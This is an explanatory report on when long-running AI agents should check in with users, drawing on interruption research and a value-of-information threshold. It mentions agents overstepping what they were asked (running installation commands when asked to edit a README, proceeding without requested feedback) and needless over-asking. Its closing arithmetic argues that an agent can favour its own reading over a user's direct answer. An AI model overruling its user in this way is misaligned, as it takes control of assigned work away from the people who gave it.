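# When Long-Running AI Agents Should Stop to Check In with Their Users

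## What a check-in is and what the agent has to decide

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as write. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) lists actions such as running code, calling other software and sending messages to other agents. A coding agent reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands. A computer-use agent works through the same screen a person would use. According to *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), it typically takes periodic screenshots, uses a model that can read images to work out what is on the screen, and then clicks or types, for instance to enter a city on a hotel booking site.

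Each such action is a step. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a mistake at step 5 can spoil everything up to step 50. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reserves "long-horizon" for tasks that take dozens to hundreds of sequential actions, where a person is available to help but interrupting them is a burden. Much everyday use involves fewer actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an average of about 10 actions per user instruction across some 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026, though some instructions set off more than 100.

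During a long task the user is usually doing something else, which is the point of handing it over. Faced with checking every step, one of the people Zhou and colleagues interviewed said "I'd rather do it myself". Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, design for a user who gives a task a few seconds of attention at a time while it runs for minutes or hours. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to write instructions for work that an AI would do alone over an extended period, possibly days. When results take that long, people cannot correct a vague instruction by trial and error, so they try to foresee every ambiguity before the work starts, but they will miss some.

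The user has the answers the agent needs but isn't watching it work. A check-in is any point during the task when the agent asks the user for information, confirmation or approval, whether by choice or because a rule requires it.

### An invented example

The example used throughout is invented. An employee tells an agent to remove inactive customer accounts from the company's database and write a report afterwards, then goes into a meeting. The job takes 60 steps. In the first 39, the agent explores the database, decides which accounts are inactive and lists them. At step 40, it permanently deletes the listed records. In the last 20, it tidies up related systems and writes the report.

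The instruction does not define "inactive", which could mean no login for a year or no purchase for a year. A customer who pays every month by standing order but never logs in is inactive only under the first definition. The instruction also does not specify the format of the report, which could be a spreadsheet or a page of text.

### The kinds of check-in

An agent asks a **clarification question** to get information it lacks, such as "Does 'inactive' mean no login or no purchase?" In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that use software tools, a user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" and the agent finds several shirts. Sometimes the agent discovers what it lacks only after it starts work. It may know which shirt the user means but find that the larger size the user wants is out of stock, so it needs a new goal from the user. A **blocker** is a gap or contradiction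 that the agent cannot resolve without the user. The meaning of "inactive" is a blocker only if the company's files contain no definition, so the agent should check them before asking.

A **confirmation** asks the user to verify a plan or the work done so far. At step 39 the agent could show the list and ask whether these are the right accounts. This can help even when the agent has no doubts, because the user may catch mistakes it has not noticed. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of check-in very rare in the nine agents they tried. Most ran to the end without stopping. Some could pause, but only when they were stuck because they lacked a login or payment details.

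An **approval request** asks permission for one specific action before the agent takes it, such as the deletion at step 40. Claude Code sends many of these by default. According to the *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, the agent needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started. Users can switch to automatic approval.

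Published work does not keep these terms distinct. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) uses "confirmation" for the agent asking before it completes a purchase or sends an email, which this report calls an approval request. *AppWorld-UL* uses the word the same way for a user who wants to be asked before buying if the price has gone up. The distinction matters because agreeing to one request does not mean agreeing to the other. An employee who glances at a phone and approves "Delete 2,300 inactive accounts?" has permitted the deletion without learning what the agent took "inactive" to mean. Even an employee who has checked the list may still want a backup before allowing the deletion. A single message can make both requests if it shows the list, explains how the agent defined "inactive" and asks for permission.

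Two other kinds of message are closely related to check-ins. A **progress report** tells the user how the work is going. **Handing the task back** means passing control to the user for a part the agent cannot or is not allowed to do, such as typing a password. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry describes control passing in both directions between that agent and its user. Handing the task back counts as a check-in if the agent intends to continue afterwards, because it is waiting for something only the user can supply. It doesn't count if the agent gives up for good, because the task is then over.

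A check-in differs from an interruption, which the user starts. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, describes a user who asked for a change to a README file (the text that introduces a software project) and saw the agent start running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The agent stopped because the user happened to be watching, not because it decided to. Anthropic counts such interruptions separately from the stops Claude Code makes itself, such as those to offer a choice of approaches or request credentials.

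OpenAI's "watch mode" falls between the two. When the agent is working somewhere sensitive, such as a logged-in bank account, it pauses if the user goes inactive or leaves the page. The user has to be present but isn't asked a question, so this is supervision rather than a check-in. It also means the user can't be in the meeting while the agent does this work.

### Four separate judgements

An agent has to decide whether to ask, when to ask, what to ask and what to do until the answer comes. It can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, a well-worded question about "inactive" is useless if the agent asks it at step 41.

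**Whether to ask.** The companies that build agents warn against both asking too little and asking too much. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wants Claude to ask when an instruction is truly ambiguous, but lists needless check-ins on simple agentic tasks among the habits that make it annoying. OpenAI expects its models to fill in unstated details themselves in agentic work while limiting side effects (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Neither position settles when an agent should ask in a given job. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) offers a more usable test, which is for the model to work out which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants. The format of the report affects only the last few steps, while the meaning of "inactive" determines what step 40 destroys.

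*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for messages from agents to people, sets a rule for when an agent should continue, halt or contact a person. The agent contacts a person if its confidence in the next action drops below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if it is going in circles. In the paper's one worked scenario, an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, cannot tell which of two configuration files is live, so its confidence falls below 0.8 and it asks. The paper gives no argument for 0.8, and the right level must depend on how much trouble a question causes and how much harm a mistake would do.

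**When to ask.** *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for treating clarification as something an agent either can or cannot do, regardless of timing. In the deletion job, the agent could ask what "inactive" means at step 1, before it knows anything about the database. By step 12, it may have found that the database stores both login and purchase dates, and can ask the user to choose between them. If it waits until step 39, the answer may require it to redo the whole list.

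**What to ask.** The employee can answer "No login for a year, or no purchase for a year? They differ on 400 accounts" in seconds, whereas "How should I proceed?" makes them reconstruct the problem in the middle of a meeting. Liang and colleagues require every request to include the reason for it, what has happened so far and what the person needs to do. What the agent asks about matters as much as how it words the question. Jin and colleagues point out that asking about every ambiguity gives the work of interpretation back to the user. They regard distinguishing gaps that change what the agent does from choices it can make within its remit as an open problem.

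**What to do while waiting.** Liang and colleagues base what the agent does on the kind of message it sent. A request for permission stops the agent at once. A clarification question pauses only the work it concerns, and a notification pauses nothing. For long waits, the agent can save its state, shut down and resume when the reply arrives. So while the employee is in the meeting, the agent could still find out which other systems refer to the customer records, since it needs that information under either definition.

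The agent also needs a policy for what to do when the user doesn't reply. The AI Agent Index notes that ChatGPT's agent sometimes goes ahead if the user doesn't give the feedback it asked for. That is sensible when the question is about the format of a report, but it would be disastrous at step 40. If a question can wait, Jin and colleagues would have the task hold it until the user comes back.

### Four outcomes

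Whatever the agent decides about a given gap, the result falls into one of four boxes.

| | The agent needed the answer | The agent did not need the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **It asked** | *Asked and needed.* The employee says "no purchase", and the loyal customers keep their accounts. | *Asked and not needed.* The employee leaves the meeting to say that any report format will do. |
| **It stayed silent** | *Silent and wrong.* The agent assumes "no login" and deletes paying customers. | *Silent and right.* The agent picks a spreadsheet and the employee is content. |

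An agent over-asks when it checks in for an answer that wasn't worth the user's attention, and under-asks when it acts on a guess although a check-in would have been worth the interruption. These errors match the boxes in the table only roughly. Suppose the employee wanted a page of text and the agent, without asking, produced a spreadsheet. The agent guessed wrong, but converting the file takes a minute and leaving the meeting to answer a question might have been more trouble, so staying silent was still the better choice. Or suppose the agent picked one of the two definitions of "inactive" at random, deleted the records and happened to be right. That result belongs in the best box, even though the decision was terrible. To judge an agent fairly, we have to look at what it could have known when it chose, which is much harder to observe than the result.

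Even whether a question was needed is hard to tell, because it depends on what would have happened without the answer. Pu and colleagues test this by removing a piece of information from a task that agents can otherwise do, then running the task several times. If every run fails, they call the gap outcome-critical. If results vary, they call it divergent, and if the agents reliably work out the missing piece for themselves, they call it benign. These labels depend on the models tested. A stronger model might infer what those models could not, and asking the question would then interrupt the user unnecessarily.

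### Borderline cases

A *progress report that needs no reply* is not a check-in, though it still takes time to read. Real messages often mix reports with questions. One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues wrote a rule requiring a daily update that covered, among other things, what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do the next day. The same participant told it to get in touch immediately whenever it was uncertain. A message is a check-in if anything the agent does next depends on a reply, so an item under "where I am stuck" is a clarification question if the agent is waiting for an answer.

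A message with five questions is one check-in containing five clarification questions. The user is interrupted once but has to answer five times, so tests that count messages and tests that count questions will rate the same agent differently. Some people prefer bundles. *PrefIx* (2026), which concerns how agents adapt to such preferences, includes a type of user who wants to confirm once for a whole group of related actions. Jin and colleagues warn that grouping can delay an urgent decision. Adding the question about the report format to the one about "inactive" is harmless, but holding back the one about "inactive" until the agent has four more questions would do harm.

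*A guess disclosed only in the final report* is not a check-in, because the user can no longer influence the work. An agent that writes "I treated accounts with no login for a year as inactive" at step 60 is being honest and useful, but it stayed silent while it acted on the guess, whether the guess was right or wrong. If it had posted the same sentence at step 12 and carried on, that would have been a progress report, and an employee who happened to read it would have had 28 steps to interrupt.

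### How researchers test this

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare agents on the same work. Having a person answer questions in every run would be slow and expensive, so benchmarks that involve questions often use a simulated user, a program, usually a language model, that answers in the person's place. Pu and colleagues give their simulated user the complete original task and the pieces they removed from it, and they give the agent a tool for asking it questions. The simulated user answers only questions about the missing pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement.

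The simulated user in *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, is more forthcoming and volunteers a missing requirement if the agent does not ask about it. The benchmark records whether the agent met each unstated need unprompted, drew it out with a focused question or had to be told. This separates good assistants from passive ones, but failing to ask does less harm here than in the deletion job, where nobody will leave the meeting to supply a missing definition.

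Many results use pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, so an agent that fails half the time on every task would still score 87.5%. Pass@3 is a reasonable way to measure what an agent is capable of, but it overstates how often the agent would succeed for the employee with the customer database, who gets only one attempt.

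## What an interruption costs the person interrupted

Suppose the agent removing customer accounts sends its question about "inactive" while the employee is in the meeting. Noticing, reading and answering the message might take the employee 20 seconds, and then they have to catch up with the discussion. They may miss a point they would have objected to, and they may leave the meeting more tense than they otherwise would have. If they ignore the message, the agent may sit idle until the meeting ends.

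Researchers separately measure how long the person takes to answer, how long they take to get back into the other task, how many extra errors they make in it, and how much stress the interruption causes. The agent's idle time delays the job, which is a reason to ask sooner. Holding every question until the employee is free would avoid interrupting the meeting, but the accounts might not be dealt with until the afternoon.

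Most of the evidence dates from 2004 to 2011, well before long-running AI agents existed, and concerns interruptions by phone calls, pop-up windows and colleagues.

### Getting back into the other task

The *resumption lag* is the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action back on the original task. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, attribute it to memory. During an interruption, the person's original goal fades compared with the goals of the interrupting task, so on returning they need a cue, such as a cursor at the end of a half-written sentence, to bring it back. If this is right, a few seconds' warning should help, because the person can use the time to connect the goal to something they will see on their return. Altmann and Trafton call the time between the warning and the interruption the *interruption lag*.

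They tested the idea on 96 students playing a planning game that involved equipping tanks with fuel and munitions. Ten times in every 20 minutes, the computer replaced the game with a radar-screen task lasting 30 to 45 seconds. The students then took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first click back in the game, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between clicks. A warning of two, four, six or eight seconds came before each interruption, during which some students could still see the game and others saw a blank screen. Seeing the game reliably shortened the resumption lag only when the warning lasted eight seconds. Even that is modest support for the theory, because with longer warnings the students who saw a blank screen got slower, while those who could see the game got no quicker.

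Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, found that people solving simple puzzles resumed faster if they had time to prepare before the interruption, and more slowly if the experimenters changed the visual cues during it. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions, at least for interruptions of up to a minute. An agent can apply both findings by asking questions the user can answer quickly and by not covering what the user has on screen.

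These lags last seconds, but programmers have far more to reconstruct, and their delays seem to run to minutes. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 programming sessions by 85 programmers, recorded in 2005. They measured edit lag, the time from returning to the programming tool to making the first change to the code. It was under a minute in only 10% of sessions and over 30 minutes in about 30%. In the data with detailed navigation records, programmers started editing without first looking at other parts of the code in about 7% of sessions. When they resumed work on the same piece of code they had last edited, they started within a minute 35% of the time.

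Parnin and Rugaber's data show that programmers are slow to return to code after a long break, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a 20-second question. The blog post *Programmer Interrupted* treats edit lag, the time before the first edit, as time lost to an interruption, and reports that it lasts 10 to 15 minutes. But Parnin and Rugaber started a new session after any gap of 15 minutes or more, without knowing whether the programmer had been answering a colleague, eating lunch or looking something up on the web. Some of the time before the first edit also goes on debugging that the programmer would have had to do anyway.

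Programmers prepare for breaks when they can. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. When a question needs an immediate answer, they have no time to write a note first.

### Where the 23 minutes comes from

The best-known number on this subject is about 23 minutes, which UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus* gives as the time people need "to fully regain focus" after an interruption. This short item, which points to a Forbes article, credits the finding to Gloria Mark, a researcher at the university. The number does come from Mark's research, but she was not measuring how long people take to regain focus.

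Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a company that provided IT and accounting services to financial firms. An observer timed everything each person did for three days, and the researchers grouped these activities into "working spheres", roughly projects. When something pulled a person away from one project to another, they returned to the first on the same day in 77.2% of cases, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. Poynter (2005) quoted a press report of this result that October, correctly describing 25 minutes as the time to return to the task.

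*The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008), a set of slides covering observations of 36 people, gives the more familiar average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to resume interrupted work. It also reports that 81.9% of interrupted work resumed the same day. Mark gave the same numbers in an interview with Gallup.

So the 23 minutes is the time people spent away from a project, mostly doing other work. According to the slides, they worked on an average of 1.92 other projects before returning, and a typical stretch on one project lasted about ten and a half minutes. Two stretches would account for about 20 of the 23 minutes. The average also overstates the typical absence. In the 2005 data the standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, which means some very long absences raised the average.

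There are two further reasons not to apply the 23-minute figure to an agent's question. About half of the interruptions in the 2005 study were self-inflicted, as when someone broke off to take care of a personal matter. Mark and colleagues also left out interruptions about the project a person was already working on, because workers tended to find those helpful. An employee who answers the agent and turns straight back to a meeting has not lost 23 minutes. Multiplying the number of check-ins by 23 minutes would therefore overstate the time lost and suggest that agents should almost never ask.

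The study shows that people often don't go straight back to what they were doing before an interruption. The workers said that after switching projects they sometimes forgot what they had been doing, and one described retesting things that were already tested. If an agent's message leads its user to open the project, look around and start fixing something else, the interruption will last much longer than it takes to answer the question.

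### Speed, errors and stress

A different study by Mark found that people worked faster when interrupted, and it did not compare well-timed and poorly timed interruptions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, the 2026 study of clarification timing, nevertheless credits Mark's study with measuring the "recovery cost of poorly timed interruptions".

For *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human resources manager answering email after a holiday. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" telephoned or sent an instant message roughly every two minutes. In one set, the supervisor's questions were about human resources, such as how many employees were in the department that day. In the other, the questions were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for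 240 people.

| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The times exclude time spent dealing with the supervisor, so the experiment does not show that interruptions save time overall. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect to lose time to interruptions make up for it by working faster and writing less, but feel more stress as a result. They also allow that the faster pace may have hidden a delay after each interruption. Errors did not increase, but the study counted only slips such as typos and misspelled names, not hasty advice.

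The pattern may not be general. A 2010 working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, reported the reverse, that interruptions made tasks take longer but had no effect on stress, pressure or flow. People may be able to trade some time for stress, or stress for time, depending on the situation. Someone with a deadline and an easy task can hurry, while someone doing difficult work may have no choice but to take longer.

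*On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) reports an experiment in which interruptions did increase errors. Fifty people did short tasks such as adding four numbers, counting words in a table and answering questions about a passage. For half of them, a side task filled the main work area about halfway through two out of every three main tasks. Side tasks included choosing a title for a news item and deciding whether to sell some shares. The other half did the same side tasks between main tasks, so only the timing differed.

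Participants interrupted mid-task made about two errors per ten tasks, compared with one in the other group. Their anxiety rose by 11.7 points during the session on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 6.3 points in the other group, and they found the side tasks more annoying. They also took 3% to 27% longer on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones, not counting time spent on the side task. The hardest task, adding, took 39.1 seconds with an interruption and 31.5 without. But the two groups' overall completion times did not differ significantly, so the evidence on errors and anxiety is stronger than the evidence on speed.

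People made the errors no more often in the tasks that were interrupted than in the ones they completed without interruption. Bailey and Konstan think that people who expected another interruption reserved some attention for it. If so, an agent that might ask something at any moment could reduce its user's concentration even when it asks nothing.

People also did the side tasks about 15% faster when these interrupted a main task, although this result was only marginally significant. Bailey and Konstan attribute this to people wanting to get back to the main task. If so, a user interrupted by an agent's question may give a hasty answer. The employee who replies from the meeting, for example, may choose "no login" because it is the first option.

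### Better and worse moments

Bailey and Konstan's main tasks took about 15 to 50 seconds, so holding a side task until the main one was finished delayed the side task by seconds and avoided much of the harm. Most real work has no such obvious gaps. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey looked for natural breaks within a task. They showed 25 people recordings of someone working at a computer and asked them to mark where one part of the work ended and the next began. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the points many viewers agreed on, and that the worst would be in the middle of small actions whose boundaries viewers did not agree on.

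Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarized video clips and searched for publications. They were either left uninterrupted or interrupted by a full-screen news item at a best, worst or random moment. In the editing task, a best moment was just after the person had corrected a mistake, and a worst moment was while they were typing a correction. Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher at the worst moments than at the best. Participants also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments.

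Timing made no significant difference to how long the tasks took or to the resumption lag, but the software logged times only to the nearest second, so it could have missed lags of the size that Altmann and Trafton found. The evidence that the best moments were better than random ones is also weaker than the evidence that they were better than the worst ones. The best moments produced reliably less time pressure than random moments, but the differences in annoyance and frustration could have been chance. With 16 participants, the study gives good grounds for not interrupting people in mid-sentence, but weaker grounds for building an elaborate system to find the perfect moment.

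### Four ways to deliver an interruption

A program with something to ask can leave the timing to itself, to the person, to another program or to a timetable. McFarlane (1998), in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, compared these four methods in an experiment with 36 people:

- *Immediate*: the message appears at once and demands a response.
- *Negotiated*: the program announces that it has a message, and the person decides when to deal with it.
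- *Mediated*: another program judges when the person is available and delivers the message then.
- *Scheduled*: messages arrive at times fixed in advance, such as every half hour.

McFarlane's detailed predictions received mixed support, which suggested that the methods involve trade-offs and none is best for every purpose. In the deletion job, an immediate question might get the fastest answer but disrupt the meeting most. A negotiated question, such as a badge on the agent's window, would let the employee finish a sentence first, but they might forget about it. A mediated question would depend on how well the mediator can judge the employee's situation. A scheduled question would be predictable, which should help with the expectation of interruption that Bailey and Konstan described, but an agent that got stuck just after a scheduled slot would have a long wait.

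Nearly all the experiments described above used immediate delivery. Altmann and Trafton's students had no control over when the radar task started, and Mark's participants were told to pick up the telephone straight away. Their results may therefore overstate how much an agent's question disrupts the user when it waits quietly in a window. Most agents that run in a terminal or browser tab already use something close to negotiated delivery. A user who is elsewhere won't see the question until they look, and the agent sits idle until then.

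### Estimating the cost and holding the message

Mediated delivery needs an estimate of how disruptive an interruption would be at that moment. In 2003, Eric Horvitz and Johnson Apacible of Microsoft Research described a way to learn such estimates for a particular person. Their software recorded the person's computer activity, sound and video from the office, and entries from an online calendar. The person then reviewed the recordings, marked how disruptive an interruption would have been at each point, and assigned a sum of money to each level of disruption. The software learned from these examples to predict the level using only the recorded signals.

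Because the prediction is uncertain, the estimate is an average weighted by probability. If *E* is the evidence from the signals, *p*(*s* | *E*) is the probability that the person is in state *s* given that evidence, and *c*(*s*) is the cost of interrupting them in that state, then

expected cost of interruption = Σ *p*(*s* | *E*) × *c*(*s*), summed over all the states.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the employee is concentrating, in which case an interruption would cost them $4, and a 40% chance that they are half listening, in which case it would cost $0.50. The expected cost is 0.6 × $4 + 0.4 × $0.50 = $2.60. A program can compare this cost with the value of delivering the message, much as in Horvitz's 1999 rule for deciding whether to act or ask.

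This method has two weaknesses when used for agents. It learns from people's own judgements of how disruptive an interruption is, which can differ from the measured disruption. The office workers that Mark shadowed thought interruptions about their current project were helpful, but in the email experiment related questions were just as disruptive as unrelated ones. The method also requires watching the user. A coding agent usually sees only a project's files and its own messages, which don't show whether the user is in a meeting. Access to a calendar would help a little and a microphone would help more, but few people would want the microphone. Mark described the same trade-off with privacy to Gallup when discussing systems that show colleagues when someone is free.

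*Bounded deferral* needs less information. The program holds the message until the person seems to be free, but only up to a deadline, when it delivers the message regardless. If the person becomes free in time, the only cost is the delay. If they stay busy, they suffer both the full delay and the interruption. Let *p* be the probability that the person becomes free before the deadline *d*, *w* the average wait when they do, *k* the cost of each minute's delay, and *I* the extra cost of interrupting someone who is busy. Then

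expected cost = *p* × *k* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × (*I* + *k* × *d*).

Suppose a question must be asked within 10 minutes, and asking it while the employee is busy causes a loss of 4 units. There is a 70% chance that the employee will be free before the deadline, after 5 minutes on average. If each minute of delay adds a loss of 0.1 units, the expected loss from waiting is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (4 + 1) = 1.85 units, less than half the loss from asking at once. If each minute adds a whole unit, the expected loss from waiting is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (4 + 10) = 7.7 units, so the agent should interrupt immediately.

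Each minute of delay does almost no harm while the agent still has related systems to map, but much more once all the remaining work depends on the answer. The deadline here applies only to delivering the question and doesn't allow the agent to go ahead without a reply.

### People supervising agents

The interruptions in the older experiments were mostly of no use to the people interrupted. Nobody in Adamczyk and Bailey's study needed a title for a news story. Answering an agent's question, however, improves the result of work the user assigned. This makes the interruption more beneficial, but not necessarily less disruptive. If the employee is watching the agent work, a question about "inactive" is part of what they are already doing, and may be the kind of interruption that Mark's office workers welcomed. If they are in the meeting, the same question has little to do with what they are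 doing.

Even a shared topic may not make an interruption much less disruptive. The related questions in the email experiment concerned human resources but didn't help participants with the email they were working on. It is reasonable to guess that a question about the function a programmer has open would be easier to answer, but the email experiment doesn't test this.

Agents also add a difficulty that the experiments were designed to avoid. A participant could choose the title of a news item by reading the item, but to answer an agent, users must first remember a task they handed over some time ago and haven't thought about since. In 300 test sessions with models from late 2025, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that the only two models that asked questions asked their first, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through the task. In a two-hour job, that would be about an hour after the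 user gave the instructions. If Altmann and Trafton are right about memory, the user then has two fading goals to retrieve, first the agent's and then their own. The agent can provide a cue for the first by summarizing what it has done so far. The best it can do for the second is let users reach a stopping point in their own work before they reply.

Recent research on agents has begun to measure the effort of answering questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had participants compare pairs of conversations containing the same number of questions. Excluding ties, participants judged the conversation with the higher attention cost score to be more effortful 75% of the time, so the wording and usefulness of questions matter as well as their number. But participants were judging transcripts and had no work of their own to return to, so the comparison doesn't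 measure resumption lag.

Adamczyk and Bailey looked for natural breaks in the user's work, but an agent mostly knows about the breaks in its own. Finishing the list of accounts at step 39 gives the agent a convenient point to ask for confirmation, but the employee could be presenting a budget. The user's breaks can depend on the agent's, however, because a user who knows that the list will be ready at about three o'clock can plan to be free then.

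Supervising several agents makes this harder. If five agents each ask one question every half hour, their user gets a question every six minutes. With 15 agents, it is every two minutes, the rate that made Mark's participants more stressed within about 20 minutes. Each question may also concern a different project, so answering one agent interrupts the user's thinking about another. A user who answers many approval requests this way may stop reading them properly. Someone whose whole job is supervising agents might suffer less, because they would have no other task to lose track of. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, lists supervising "background autonomous services" among the activities in which interruptions are unavoidable.

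No single agent can solve this by managing only its own questions, because an agent that asks twice an hour can't detect that 14 others are doing the same. A coordinator that receives all the questions has to put them in order, hold the ones that can wait and group those about the same project. This is McFarlane's mediated delivery, with the coordinator between the agents and the user.

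## The threshold at which asking beats acting

Interrupting the user does some harm, and so does guessing wrong. An agent that can measure both harms in the same unit can compare them, which gives a simple rule for when to ask. Deriving the rule takes a few lines of algebra, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the numbers that go into it.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the agent's best guess about what the user wants is right with probability *p*. Let *c* be the loss from asking and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong guess. For now, assume that the user always knows the answer and that acting on a right guess causes no loss.

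If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks, it pays *c* for certain and then gets the action right. Asking is cheaper when *c* < (1 − *p*) × *L*. Dividing both sides by *L* and rearranging gives

ask when *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the ask threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that it is the only threshold that minimizes expected loss, provided the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate.

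In the deletion job, suppose a question takes up 5 minutes of the employee's time, mostly to catch up with the meeting afterwards. The loss from misreading "inactive" depends on how far the mistake gets.

| Result of a wrong guess | *L* | Ask if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has to redo its list | 10 minutes | 0.50 |
| The employee restores the accounts from a backup | 60 minutes | 0.92 |
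| Staff rebuild the records by hand | 600 minutes | 0.99 |

An agent that is 95% sure has an expected loss of half a minute in the first case, 3 minutes in the second and 30 minutes in the third, so it should ask only in the third.

A wrong guess about the report's format would waste about a minute, so the threshold is 1 − 5/1 = −4. No probability is that low, so the agent should never interrupt the meeting to ask about the format. But if it is already sending the question about "inactive", adding a second question might take the employee only another 10 seconds. The threshold then rises to 0.83, and an agent with no idea which format the employee prefers should include the question. The *c* in the rule is the extra time this particular question takes, not the average time a question takes.

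Only the ratio of *c* to *L* matters, so any fixed threshold implies a particular value of that ratio. A2H's proposed threshold of 0.8 is right if *L* is exactly five times *c*. An agent that used only this threshold would delete the accounts when 85% sure, accepting an expected loss of 90 minutes to save the employee 5 minutes. A2H avoids this only because a separate rule sends irreversible actions to a person.

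### Howard and Horvitz

The rule is a special case of the *value of information*, which the decision theorist Ronald Howard set out in 1966. *Reflections on information and information value* (Sheridan, 1995) describes it as the difference between what someone can gain by acting with a piece of knowledge and without it. Howard's example was a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. If the company knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below it, so the most it should pay for that knowledge is the extra profit it expects to make. Information that could not change the decision is worth nothing. In the deletion job, the user's answer saves an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*, so the agent should ask if that loss is greater than *c*, the burden of asking.

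*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software that offers help. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read the user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, which it had learned to do from about 1,000 example messages. It could then do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wants the help and another for when they don't. Each option's expected value is then a straight line when plotted against the probability, and LookOut picks the option whose line is highest. The best option typically changes at two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

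The upper threshold is the one derived above. The lower one matters when an agent considers work that nobody assigned. Suppose the agent notices duplicate accounts while exploring the database and could merge them. If the employee would have wanted the merge but the agent does nothing, the employee will lose 20 minutes later. Doing nothing therefore has an expected loss of 20*p* minutes, and asking is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds 5/20 = 0.25. If an unwanted merge takes 60 minutes to undo, the agent should ask when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.92. If a question took more than 15 minutes, this range would vanish, and the agent should either merge the accounts or leave them, without asking.

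Horvitz also let the values change with the user's situation. The more deeply a user is concentrating on something else, the worse an unwanted calendar window is, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants the window before opening it. An agent working in the background should instead require a lower probability of being right when its user is concentrating, because its questions interrupt the user and its actions don't. If the employee is at their desk with nothing urgent to do and a question takes 1 minute of their time instead of 5, the threshold for a 60-minute mistake rises from 0.92 to 0.98.

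Sometimes doing part of a task is better than either asking or acting on a guess. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. In the deletion job, the agent could delete only the accounts that are inactive under both definitions. Its question about the 400 disputed ones could then wait until after the meeting.

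### When the user may be wrong

Users sometimes misremember, misread the question or, as Bailey and Konstan's experiment suggests, answer hastily to get back to what they were doing. Suppose the reply leads to the right action with probability *q*. Asking then costs *c* plus an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *L*, and it beats acting when

*c* + (1 − *q*) × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *L*, which simplifies to *p* < *q* − *c*/*L*.

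With *q* = 0.9, the threshold falls from 0.92 to about 0.82 when *L* = 60 minutes, and from 0.99 to 0.89 when *L* = 600 minutes. The threshold never rises above *q*, however large the loss, because an agent more reliable than its user gains nothing by doing what the user says.

It might seem that a second opinion should help even then. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that "inactive" means no login, and the employee replies "no purchase" from the meeting. If such replies are right 90% of the time, the probability that the agent was right all along is (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9), or about 68%. The agent should still favour its own reading, so the reply would not have changed what it did and, by Howard's reasoning, was worth nothing. What would help is a better question, for example one that shows the employee a few of the customers about to disappear, since that could raise *q*.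 (An agent that overrules a direct answer has other problems, which the arithmetic leaves out.)

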